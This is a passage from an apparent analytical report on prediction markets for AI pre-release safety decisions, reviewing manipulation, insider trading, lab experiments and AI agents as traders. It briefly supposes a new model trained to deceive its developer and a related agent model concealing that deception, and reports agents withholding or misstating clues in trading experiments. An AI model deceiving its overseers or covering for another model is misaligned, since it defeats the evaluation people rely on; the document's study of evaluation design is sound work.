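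This seems to contradict Hanson and Oprea, who argue that uncertainty about the manipulator can make prices more accurate, but the difference is in who holds the evidence. A manipulator can subsidize other people's research, but that research can't replace evidence that only the manipulator has. Hanson and Oprea's argument therefore has some force when twelve evaluators have overlapping tests, while Chen and colleagues better describe a market where only the launch team knows how a safeguard works.

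The sponsor could make honest trading worthwhile by raising b to about $1.43 million, as calculated above for a $200,000 stake, or by offsetting the stake directly. Chen and colleagues mention work by Craig Boutilier on payments that, added to an expert's own stake in the decision, make honest reporting the best policy. In this example, the developer could pay the launch team $200,000 if it cancels the release. Such payments work only if the sponsor knows the size of the stake.

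### Traders who can cause the event

A bet can also give traders a reason to influence the outcome. When the red team in the test example raises an alarm and moves the price from 10 cents to 40, its contracts pay about $570,000 more if there is an incident than if there isn't. Someone on the team who could leak a working attack would have a strong motive to do so. If the team instead bets on safety after a clean test, it is about $258,000 better off without an incident, which gives it a motive to fix problems but also to keep quiet about them.

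*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) looks for payment rules that never reward a participant for harming the sponsor. Such rules exist, but in the worst case their cost relative to ordinary rules grows in proportion to the number of participants. With a dozen evaluators, this could cancel the saving from sharing one market.

Traders may find it easier to influence the settlement than to cause a real incident. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models contracts that depend on the price of an asset, where a trader can buy or sell the asset to change the result. Manipulation is most profitable when those trades can still decide the contract. A safety contract that pays if a model fails more than 5% of its tests would have a similar weakness when the failure rate is close to 5%, since altering or omitting a few tests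 could change the result. People who choose or run the tests shouldn't be allowed to bet on them.

### The people who know most

Most of the people with direct evidence about an unreleased model work for the developer or for evaluators under confidentiality agreements. Excluding them removes conflicts of interest, but it could leave a market with almost no information. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.72 million accounts on the public platform Polymarket, in which 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the price movement towards the right answer. The analysis flagged 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on non-public information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a separate study which found that markets with informed traders produced better forecasts than those without.

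Polymarket and Kalshi have courted traders with inside information because their bets make prices more informative, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. OpenAI, however, fired an employee for using its confidential information on outside prediction markets, according to a 2026 Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company said its policies forbid using such information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. *ForesightFlow* lists several OpenAI product launches among the events with suspected informed trading.

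Other employers also acted in 2026:

- Goldman Sachs banned its staff from certain prediction markets, as Cohen (2026) reported in *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms*.
- By November, at least half of the US banks that regulators consider systemically important limited employees' personal trades, according to Haque (2026), in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*.
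- Apple set out restrictions on the use of inside information by employees and contractors (AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026)).

Parisi (2026), in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees of Google and the accounting firm KPMG had allegedly profited from trading on inside information.

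US authorities brought their first criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market in April 2026. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, brought its own action. Platforms also enforce rules against insider trading. Kalshi accused a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast of insider trading over trades of only about $4,000, and the editor's employer then fired the editor, as Pollard (2026) reported in *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*.

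A safety market run by the developer would differ from all of these cases because the developer would want people to use confidential information. The developer would still have to say so explicitly. Read literally, OpenAI's rule would forbid employees from profiting in a safety market unless the company made an exception, and outside evaluators would need similar permission in their contracts.

The sponsor would have to keep the price confidential as well, because anyone who saw it jump from 10 cents to 40 could infer that somebody had found something and bet on the release date elsewhere. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. The sponsor would therefore have to ban participants from related outside bets. Such a ban would also remove one source of hidden stakes.

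### Rules for who may trade

Position limits make it harder to manipulate the price and reduce the reward for causing harm, but they also weaken warnings. Suppose each evaluator may hold at most 1,000 contracts and b is $10,000. Nobody can gain more than $1,000 by causing an incident. But a red team with strong evidence can raise the price from 10 cents to only 10.9 cents, and if all twelve evaluators buy as much as they can, the price reaches only 27 cents. A smaller b would let each evaluator move the price further, but it would also help manipulators.

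Some limit on position size still seems sensible. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study of a large biased trader, cites evidence that well-funded or highly motivated traders can keep prices distorted for meaningful periods. The limit should apply to a whole organization, since colleagues could otherwise split a position between them.

Disclosing traders' stakes helps because known stakes do less damage than hidden ones. But it conflicts with keeping traders anonymous, because in a group of twelve a label such as "launch team" nearly identifies the trader. A trusted outsider could collect the names and stakes privately and exclude anyone whose stake is too large. The other traders still wouldn't know how to interpret each trade, but the stakes they need to worry about would be smaller.

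Someone excluded from trading can still give evidence to the other evaluators, who judge how strong it is. The sponsor could also allow trades in one direction only. If the launch team may buy incident contracts but not sell them, it can warn of a danger but can't push the price down to save the launch. Team members who could cause an incident should not trade at all.

Play money avoids paying employees for confidential information, but it doesn't remove outside motives. Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* describes a candidate for the US Congress who asked supporters to buy his shares on a play-money site. A manipulator on such a site gives up nothing of value, and an evaluator can't use the winnings to pay for a $20,000 test. Real money with modest limits and an outside administrator seems better for a small market among professional evaluators. The developer should treat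 a price near the cut-off as a reason to examine the evidence again, so that no one can decide the release by spending $79 to move the price.

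## Experiments with small groups of human traders

Even twelve honest evaluators might fail to combine what they know, because people miscalculate, lose interest and misread each other. Laboratory experiments can measure this directly because the experimenters hand out the evidence. They can calculate the price a perfect reasoner would reach with all of it and compare that with the traders' price. The experiments below used coin flips, made-up assets and questions about world politics. None involved AI models, and some resemble a safety market much more than others.

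### Three students and a few coin flips

Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, tested Caltech undergraduates in groups of three and paid them about $35 each. In the easy problem, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. Each student privately saw between two and four flips, and the group had to forecast the chance that another flip of the same coin would land heads. Without any evidence, the right forecast is 30%. A student who has seen three heads and one tail should raise it to 37%, and no evidence can justify a forecast below 20% or above 40%.

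In the hard problem, three coins were in an unknown order, and the group had to assign a probability to each of the eight possible results of flipping them. Two of the coins were equally likely to land heads and differed only in how often they matched the third. Few people could work out the right answer in their heads.

Each group used two of four methods, for eight rounds each. One was an ordinary order book. Another was a pari-mutuel pool, as at a racetrack, where the winners share all the money bet. The third was Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The fourth was a repeated poll, in which the students reported their probabilities five times, seeing the average between reports so they could revise. Everyone in the group then received the same payment, based on the score of the final average.

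The table gives the average distance between the group's final forecast and the ideal one, so lower is better. The two problems have different numbers of outcomes, so their errors aren't directly comparable. The last column shows how often the group came closer to the ideal forecast than someone who had read the instructions but seen no flips.

| Method | Error, easy problem | Error, hard problem | Beat the no-evidence forecast, hard problem |
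|---|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 | 0% of rounds |
| Pari-mutuel pool | 0.295 | 0.605 | 4% |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 25% |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 31% |

In the hard problem, the market scoring rule's error was 24% lower than the order book's, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). This supports Hanson's case for using a market maker when there are few traders. The poll's average error was lower still, but the difference between it and the market scoring rule could easily be chance (p = 0.324). In the easy problem, the market scoring rule had the largest error, but none of the differences were statistically significant. *Prediction Markets*, the version published in 2010, makes its main claim only about the poll and the order book, and only for complex information.

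The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each method's 32 rounds per problem came from only four groups of three students. The groups stayed together, so one confused student could spoil eight rounds. The scoring rule and the poll also cost their sponsor about 35 cents per student per round in the hard problem, while the order book cost nothing.

The last column is the most worrying for a sponsor. In the hard problem, even the best method usually did worse than the no-evidence forecast, which ignores the group. Results were only a little better in the easy problem, where each method beat that forecast in 36% to 41% of rounds. For a developer, using the no-evidence forecast would mean keeping its opening estimate of 10% and not running a market.

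Professional evaluators might do better than these students. The coin evidence was weak, so in the easy problem a forecast of 30% was never more than ten points from the ideal, and a group had to be quite precise to improve on it. By contrast, a single alarm in the earlier test example raises the risk from 10% to 40%. The students also had no experience and little time. In the hard problem, the market scoring rule started all eight outcomes at equal odds, although anyone could calculate from the instructions that three tails had a 32% chance and three heads about 5%. A sponsor can avoid that handicap by opening the market at its own best estimate.

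### Why the poll held up

Healy and colleagues suggest several reasons for the pattern, including limited attention. With eight contracts to watch instead of two outcomes, order-book traders made about half as many trades per minute, and 46% of those trades were in the two most active contracts. They left the contracts for three tails and three heads badly mispriced, though those probabilities didn't depend on anyone's private evidence. Traders using the market scoring rule spread their attention more evenly because they could change the whole forecast at once. When they concentrated on a few outcomes, their errors were larger, and this concentration accounted for about half of the variation in error.

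A market on one yes-or-no contract avoids this problem. A developer that asks about five harms in each of three models has fifteen contracts and only twelve people to watch them. The joint market described earlier would lower the sponsor's cost, but it wouldn't give the evaluators more time. It seems better to start with two or three questions that could change the release decision.

Another reason is honesty. The researchers counted people who first moved the forecast away from the ideal answer and later moved it back, as a bluffer would. They found 14 in the order book, 12 in the pari-mutuel pool, 5 in the market scoring rule and 3 in the poll. These counts probably overstate bluffing, because someone who corrected a mistake would look the same. In theory, traders might bluff against a market maker, but few appeared to do so here. The poll removes the motive to bluff because everyone earns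 the same amount.

Equal pay worked well in the laboratory partly because the traders got their evidence for free. Suppose twelve evaluators are paid equally based on the result of a poll, and one of them, a red team, has to spend $20,000 on its test. For the red team to expect to cover that cost, the other eleven must also expect $20,000 each, so the sponsor pays about $240,000 for one test. If the sponsor instead divides $20,000 among the twelve, the red team expects about $1,700 and doesn't run the test. A developer could pay for tests separately and use the poll only to combine the results.

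The last explanation is that a market scoring rule takes the last trader's report as the group's forecast, so if that report is bad, the forecast is too. This happened in 18 of the 32 rounds in the easy problem and 9 in the hard one. The poll on the easy problem had bad final reports in 28 rounds, but averaging reduced their effect, and the group's forecast was bad in only 8.

Suppose the evaluators in the safety market have correctly settled on 20 cents, and just before the close one of them misreads a log file and pushes the price to 40. With b = $10,000, the mistake loses that evaluator $915 on average, but the developer sees a risk of 40% and cancels the release. If the developer averaged twelve separate reports instead, the same mistake would raise the forecast from 20% to less than 22%. Averaging the market price over the last week, suggested earlier as a defence against manipulation,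 also protects against honest mistakes. It only helps if the evaluators have finished trading on real news before that week, since averaging dilutes a correct late warning just as much as a mistaken one.

### How much private evidence reaches the price

The coin experiment is part of a long argument about whether markets can pool private information. Economists Plott and Sunder began the experimental work on this question in 1988. In their experiment, an asset's payout depended on which of three states the experimenters had drawn, and the evidence about the state was spread among the traders. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* re-examines their classic result and cites several newer experiments that cast doubt on it.

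The best single estimate of how much of traders' information ends up in prices comes from *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices* (Page and Siemroth, 2021), which used a large set of market experiments in which the researchers knew exactly what information each trader held. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

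In the first example, the independent findings of the red team and the interpretability team should together move the risk from 10% to 36%. If the price absorbed only half of that evidence, measured in log odds, it would stop at 20 cents. A developer with a 20% cut-off would then face a borderline case, even though the full evidence would justify a clear refusal. Page and Siemroth studied markets for financial assets, and a subsidized market maker might lead traders to reveal more of their information. Still, a sponsor would be unwise to assume that the price reflects everything the evaluators know.

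Their result on public information suggests that having traders share private evidence during trading would be a cheap improvement. Once the red team has bought as many contracts as it wants, it loses nothing on them by showing its test results to the other eleven traders. If the others are convinced, they will finish moving the price, even if the red team was too cautious or too short of money to do so itself. The red team might still keep quiet if it expected to trade again, or if the results would reveal a method it wants to use on the next model. The developer could address this by requiring participants to disclose their evidence within a few days of a large trade, as a condition of taking part.

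A stable market price is not necessarily accurate. *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) reports experiments in which prices had no correlation with what the assets were really worth. The prices were still fairly stable because the traders had settled on their own norms about what the price should be. Safety evaluators could do the same if everyone in the field assumes that the risk for a new model is about 5%. The developer might then mistake the steady price for agreement based on evidence.

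*Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Jian and Sami, 2012) tested market scoring rules in the laboratory with different patterns of private evidence. Markets in which people traded in a fixed order were more accurate than markets in which anyone could trade at any time.

A fixed order would be impractical on a public exchange but easy with twelve known evaluators. If each has only one turn, nobody has a later trade to protect, so there is no reason to wait or bluff. But the first evaluator can't respond to anything the others find. A second round would fix that but bring back some of the incentive to hold evidence until the end. Given what a single bad final report did to the students, the developer should probably give the last turn to someone careful, after everyone has had time to examine the earlier trades.

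### An order book against a market maker

Researchers have run one large randomized test of Hanson's claim that a market maker helps when traders are few. It took place during a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence community. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, randomly assigned 664 people to an order book and 679 to an LMSR market (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). Both groups traded on the same questions about geopolitics, economics and public health, 147 of which settled.

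The researchers scored daily prices with a version of Brier's rule that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for certainty in the wrong answer. Always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The LMSR market averaged 0.211 and the order book 0.245, so the LMSR's error was 14% lower (p = 0.024). For a rough comparison, a well-calibrated forecaster would score about 0.211 if always 88% sure of an answer and about 0.24 if always 86% sure. The effect was small relative to how much scores varied between questions (d = 0.12).

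The LMSR's advantage seemed to come mostly from questions with few traders, as Hanson predicted. The order book did worst relative to the LMSR on questions with fewer than 100 traders, while the two were about equal on questions with more traders. This evidence is weak because traders chose which questions to trade on, so the questions with few traders may have differed in other ways, and because the correlation between the number of traders and the LMSR's advantage was only about 0.17. The sign of that correlation is also confusing, because under the definition given for the accompanying chart it would mean the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

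"Few traders" in this tournament also meant a median of 74 per question in the LMSR market and 80 in the order book, with about 300 orders per question in each. If an order book struggles with 80 traders, it will presumably do worse with twelve, so the tournament's support for a market maker over an order book should apply fairly well to smaller groups. The tournament gives much less reason to think that an LMSR market with twelve traders would be as accurate as one with 74.

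In the researchers' fitted model, the LMSR's error was about 15% lower than the order book's when a question opened but only 5% lower just before it settled. This is encouraging for release decisions, because a developer using a 12-month incident contract has to read the price in the first few weeks, and the LMSR's advantage was largest early on. But the pattern was clear only when the researchers measured time as a share of each question's life. When they measured it in days before settlement, the difference between the markets was roughly constant.

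Several features of the tournament made forecasting easier than it would be for safety evaluators. The median question lasted 82 days, and the organizers wrote each question so that they could settle it strictly. Traders used play money, and anyone who made at least 25 forecasts received a $250 gift certificate regardless of accuracy. They did not have to put up a $129,000 deposit to report an alarm. The leaderboard and the promotion of the top 2% also gave traders some reason to gamble, because finishing last was no worse than finishing in the middle. A professional testing organization with salaries to pay would be more cautious.

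A developer can learn very little about rare catastrophes from these scores, because Brier's rule is the quadratic rule discussed earlier, which barely distinguishes between small risks. Pricing a 1% risk at 0.1 cents worsens the expected score by only 0.00016. The gap between the two markets' scores was about 200 times as large, so it must have come from questions with much less extreme probabilities. Atanasov and colleagues leave rare events to future work.

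### Skilled traders and skilled forecasters

In the tournament's last season, Atanasov and colleagues compared LMSR markets with prediction polls, which ask forecasters directly for probabilities, then score and statistically combine them. They ran both with ordinary participants and with "superforecasters", people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The table shows the error on 136 questions.

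| | Ordinary participants | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team prediction poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using superforecasters lowered the error by 21%, even though there were fewer than a third as many of them. Using a poll instead of a market also lowered the error, but by an amount that chance could explain (p = 0.13). The study had little power to detect a modest difference between polls and markets, so it doesn't prove that they are equally accurate.

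The superforecasters weren't randomly assigned. Most of those who had already served a season chose to stay in the polls, so they made up 61% of the poll group but only 18% of the market group. In the previous season, such veterans scored about 0.025 better individually than newly promoted superforecasters. This imbalance could account for a good part of the 0.017 gap between the poll and the market, although individual and combined scores aren't strictly comparable. The researchers doubt that random assignment would have changed the overall result.

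The poll also had advantages that a first safety poll would lack. Its members shared information in teams of 12 to 16. Its algorithm favoured recent forecasts and gave the most accurate superforecaster about 13 times the weight of a typical one, with settings tuned on earlier seasons. A simple average of the same people's forecasts scored 0.166, much closer to the market's 0.173. Twelve evaluators with no forecasting record would have to start with something like the simple average.

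Using fewer forecasters made the polls surprisingly little worse. When the researchers averaged the forecasts of two teams, or 24 to 28 superforecasters, the score worsened only to 0.176, still better than the tuned poll of 430 ordinary participants. This is the tournament result closest in size to a dozen evaluators, but it comes from a poll. Researchers can't run the same test on the market by deleting traders from its records, because the remaining traders would have seen different prices and traded differently.

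The finding about skill is hard for a developer to apply. The tournament picked the top 2% from thousands of people who had each answered many questions, whereas a developer choosing twelve evaluators will go by job titles and reputations. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier research which found that education, professional experience and eminence have surprisingly little to do with forecasting accuracy. They also cite a comparison in which superforecasters were more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

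The twelve traders could include two or three people with strong forecasting records, under the same confidentiality agreements as everyone else. They would bring no evidence of their own, and good judgement can't replace a test result that only the red team has seen. Their job would be to notice when a finding has moved the price too much or too little.

The developer could also build track records for its own evaluators by asking them to forecast the results of tests that will finish within weeks. Polls seem better than markets for this. Among ordinary participants, the correlation between rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in the polls but only 0.20 in the markets, where one large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's ranking. Even the correlation of 0.38 came from seasons of more than 100 questions, so a ranking based on a dozen safety questions would be mostly luck.

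### Correcting a price that stops short

The superforecasters' market was too timid. The researchers applied a standard correction that pushes every price away from 50%:

corrected price = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

with a = 1.32, the value that had worked best in the previous season. The market's error fell from 0.173 to 0.161, which removed most of its disadvantage against the poll.

The liquidity parameter, b, may be part of the reason. The tournament fixed b at 250 for every question, with contracts worth $100 in play money, and each trader started with $10,000. A trader who spent it all on one question could move the price from 50% to only about 66%, and there were well over a hundred questions. With only twelve traders, a sponsor has to take even more care to match b to what the traders can afford.

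A safety market should not copy this correction. Pushing prices away from 50% makes sense if they start near 50% and don't move far enough. The incident contract opens at 10 cents, so a price that moves too little will stay too close to 10%. In an earlier example, a cautious red team believed the risk was 40% but stopped buying at 18.5 cents. The tournament's formula would change that price to 12.4%, which is further from the red team's belief and well below the 20% cut-off. The experiment by Galanis and colleagues, in which the opening price influenced the final one, is another reason to expect prices to stay too close to the opening price. A correction should therefore push prices away from the opening price, but nobody has the data to say how far.

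The developer could learn what evaluators believe more directly by asking for their probability before each trade, which would cost almost nothing. The cautious red team would enter 40% and then buy up to 18.5 cents, and the developer would see both numbers. The developer should be more suspicious of a number from a launch team that wants the model released, because the team loses no money by misstating an unscored probability. It could pay a small amount for accuracy under an ordinary scoring rule, or it could compare each statement with the trade that followed and ask for an explanation when they conflict, such as when an evaluator enters 5% and then buys incident contracts at 15 cents.

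## Experiments with AI agents as traders

AI agents could cheaply increase trading in a thin market. They can trade at any hour, for stakes too small to interest a professional, and on questions that people wouldn't spend an afternoon studying. A commercial forecasting system that Alexander (2026) tried in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8.

At that price per forecast, a sponsor can afford to run markets on small questions. Correcting a price from 10% to 20% earns a trader $444 on average when b is $10,000. With b at $200, the same correction would earn about $8.90, enough to pay for the forecast. The sponsor could open fifty of these smaller markets at 10 cents each with a combined worst-case loss of $23,026, the same as for the single incident contract.

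Adding agents to a market does not guarantee more trading. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes experimental markets with ten agents running on GPT-5.2. In pilot runs, agents with a low tolerance for risk put most or all of their money into other investments, so the researcher left them out of the experiment. A sponsor that sets up its own agents would have to decide how much risk they should tolerate, and the market price would partly reflect that choice.

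### Three agents with different clues

Trading also helps little unless the agents can learn from each other's trades. Galanis tested this in January 2026 with 1,772 markets, in each of which three agents took turns trading through an LMSR. The agents ran on eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and the small open-weight models gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. Each agent started with £1,000, and b was £100.

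The contract asked whether an invented company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country would pass a target, and each was equally likely to be true or false. The agents knew how the facts determined the answer, and together they always had enough information to work it out.

| Structure | The contract pays if | Each agent knows | The truth | Median probability on the right answer |
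|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are "yes" | One fact | All three "yes" | Almost 1 |
| Medium | All three are "yes" | One fact | Two "yes", the last "no" | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three are "yes" | One fact | All three "yes" | 0.73 |
| Hardest | Exactly two are "yes" | Two facts, a different pair for each agent | All three "yes" | 0.50 |

All four contracts are separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem rational traders should reach the right answer in every structure. In the hard structure, for example, the first agent should move the price to 25 cents and the second to 50 cents. The third can infer from those trades that both others saw a "yes", and should move the price to $1.

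The hardest structure is a version of a well-known logic puzzle. The contract pays $1 if exactly two of three facts are "yes", and nothing otherwise. Every agent sees two "yes" facts and doesn't know the third, so the first agent should set the price at 50 cents. The others learn that it saw at least one "yes", because it would have moved the price to zero if it had seen two "no" facts. The second agent also leaves the price at 50 cents, which lets the third work out the answer. If the fact hidden from the third agent were a "no", the second agent would have seen it, realized that exactly two facts were "yes", and moved the price to $1. The second agent didn't, so all three facts are "yes" and the contract is worthless.

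The agents' notes suggest that none of them recognized the puzzle, although the models could describe it fairly accurately when asked separately. People do not do much better, as most human subjects in similar experiments manage no more than two steps of this kind of reasoning.

The medians also don't show how bad some markets were. Over all 1,772 markets, the average squared error fell only from 0.274 at the opening price to 0.266 at the final price, because some final prices gave the wrong answer a probability near 100%. If every market had reached the right answer, each agent would have earned about £25 on average, but instead each lost £46. The market maker therefore made money, but that doesn't compensate a sponsor who wanted a good forecast.

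The medium and hard structures use the same contract with different facts. Suppose an incident requires three safeguards to fail, and each agent has checked one of them. In the medium structure, the third safeguard works, and the agent that checked it trades last and knows from its own check that the incident can't happen. In the hard structure, all three have failed, and the agents have to work this out from each other's trades. The comparison is worrying for safety because the typical market was right when the model was safe but unsure when it was dangerous.

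### Newer models hedge more

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price came within 10 cents of the right answer. The January figures cover only the four most capable of the twelve teams.

| Structure | January, four most capable teams | April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
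| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models did better in the first three structures but no better in the hardest, where they mainly replaced confident errors with hedging. Across all twelve January teams, 30.3% of the hardest markets ended within 10 cents of certainty in the wrong answer, and 37.6% ended near 50 cents. In April, 10.4% ended that close to certainty in the wrong answer, and 66.0% ended near 50 cents.

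A developer would prefer a price of 50 cents to a confidently wrong one, but might read it as a sign that the evidence is balanced when the agents together hold enough information to settle the question. Stronger models have come out since April, but there seems to be no published rerun with them. They may well do better when all three safeguards have failed, since results in that case were already improving, but there is less reason to expect improvement on the hardest structure.

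### Comments, longer markets and feedback

In theory, letting the agents talk to each other or trade for more rounds should not affect whether they reach the right answer. Galanis found no detectable effect from allowing public comments, prompting the agents to plan ahead, or running six or nine rounds instead of three. The opening price had no effect on average, but it did matter in the hardest structure.

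The result for comments matches the theory, but apparently for a different reason. In theory, comments don't matter because rational traders can infer everything from the prices. These agents often couldn't, and honest comments from all three would have settled any of the markets. Their public comments averaged 40 words and their private notes about 84. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds. The first two agents were hardly more open at their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest.

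Feedback didn't help either. When Galanis told the agents in 1,728 more markets what had and hadn't worked in the first wave, accuracy did not improve, and the agents withheld or misstated their clues more often.

A sponsor that wants AI agents to share evidence would do better to publish the agents' test logs automatically after they trade than to rely on a comment box.

The sponsor could also use a design in which agents don't have to interpret each other's trades. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes one in which each model submits one probability and one stake, and the stakes become the weights in the combined forecast. A model is paid according to how far its score beats a benchmark built from the other models' reports, minus a charge that grows with the square of its stake. Its best stake is therefore proportional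 to the advantage it expects over the benchmark, and a model that expects none should stake nothing. The sponsor's maximum loss is fixed in advance, however many models take part.

In tests on question answering and forecasting, weighting the models' reports by their stakes matched methods that set the weights centrally. But the models learned how much to stake from questions with known answers, and few safety questions have them. A weighted average also has the problem described at the start, since it can't fall outside the range of the individual reports, even when they rest on independent evidence that together justifies a more extreme estimate.

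### AI forecasters against market prices

AI forecasters have improved quickly on questions about public events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it sells human forecasting, but the institute also concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

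*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more recent, similar result. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the bots had trailed by about 20 points.

It is easier for AI models to match skilled human forecasters than to improve on a market price. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether their forecasts improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged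 would have scored 70.9, so on average these models' changes to the price made their forecasts less accurate.

The evidence from real trading is mixed. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a trial in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. However, a start-up founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Successful founders are more likely to talk about their results, but the results may also differ because forecasting and trading are separate skills. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a small preliminary study, improved an agent's results without changing its forecasts by changing which bets it made and how large they were.

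A developer would struggle to find out whether its own agents forecast more accurately than the market price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a 0.02 advantage in Brier score takes about 350 settled questions. At fifteen questions per release, reaching that number would take more than twenty releases, and the agents' underlying models would change long before then.

An agent also needs relevant information to forecast well. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without search or any other information. On recent events, the four Claude models had errors of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always giving the average frequency of "yes". Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones. An agent with no access to an unreleased model or its test results would have similarly little information,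 because a web search would find little about the model.

### Ten copies of one model

Suppose the red team publishes a report that justifies moving the price from 10 to 20 cents, which multiplies the odds by 2.25, and ten copies of one AI model read it. If the copies understand that they all have the same evidence, the first moves the price to 20 cents and the others don't trade. If each copy instead treats the earlier trades as independent confirmation, it multiplies the odds by 2.25 again, and the price reaches 99.7 cents after ten trades, even though all ten are based on the same report.

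Using different models helps less when their errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If ten equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average forecast is as accurate as the average of 10/(1 + 9r) independent forecasters. That is about 3.6 forecasters at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.3 at 0.77.

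The 0.77 figure probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Spiro's models were also older and had no search tools. But Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between models' squared errors on recent events. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found the same pattern in multiple-choice tests by measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong.

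Adding weaker models for variety can reduce accuracy. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did. A sponsor would probably get more from a few strong agents with different evidence than from hundreds with the same evidence.

### Judging a close relative

The developer's own models are the most convenient agents because confidential test results can stay inside the company. But they are poorly suited to judging a new model from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture.

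In the earlier test example, a clean result lowers the risk from 10% to 4.7%. A second clean result from an independent test of the same quality would lower it to 2.1%. But if the second tester is a related model that misses exactly the same dangers as the first, its clean result adds no information and the risk is still 4.7%. Traders who assumed the two tests were independent would set the price at less than half the true risk. The related model might also share the flaw that the evaluators are looking for. If training had taught the new model to deceive its developer, an agent with much the same training might have reason to hide the deception, though none of these experiments tested for this.

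Using another company's model reduces the overlap but may mean sending confidential findings to a competitor. An outside administrator could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. Choosing the most accurate models from several developers still leaves some overlap, because the same study found that accurate models share more errors.

### New tests or reactions to the price

An AI agent could earn the subsidy by running new tests on the model or by trading on what others have already found, because the market maker pays for any trade that moves the price towards the right answer.

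The stronger reason to let agents trade is that they could run new tests. The red team could profit from its $20,000 test only if b was at least about $318,000. If an agent could run a test of the same quality for less than about $630 in computing, b could stay at $10,000. Only the first agent to run it would profit, so other agents would have to find something new. A developer that owns the agents doesn't need a market, because it can order the test and pay for the computing. The subsidy makes more sense for agents owned by outsiders, who may think of tests the developer would not. Those outsiders would need access to the model before release.

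Agents that trade only in response to prices can still be useful. An agent that runs continuously could quickly correct a manipulated price, or keep buying after a cautious red team stopped before the price reached the level its evidence justified. Either trade requires the agent to have its own probability estimate, and the ForecastBench results suggest that many agents would do harm by acting on theirs. The developer could first let the agents forecast without trading, then give money only to those whose forecasts improve on the price.

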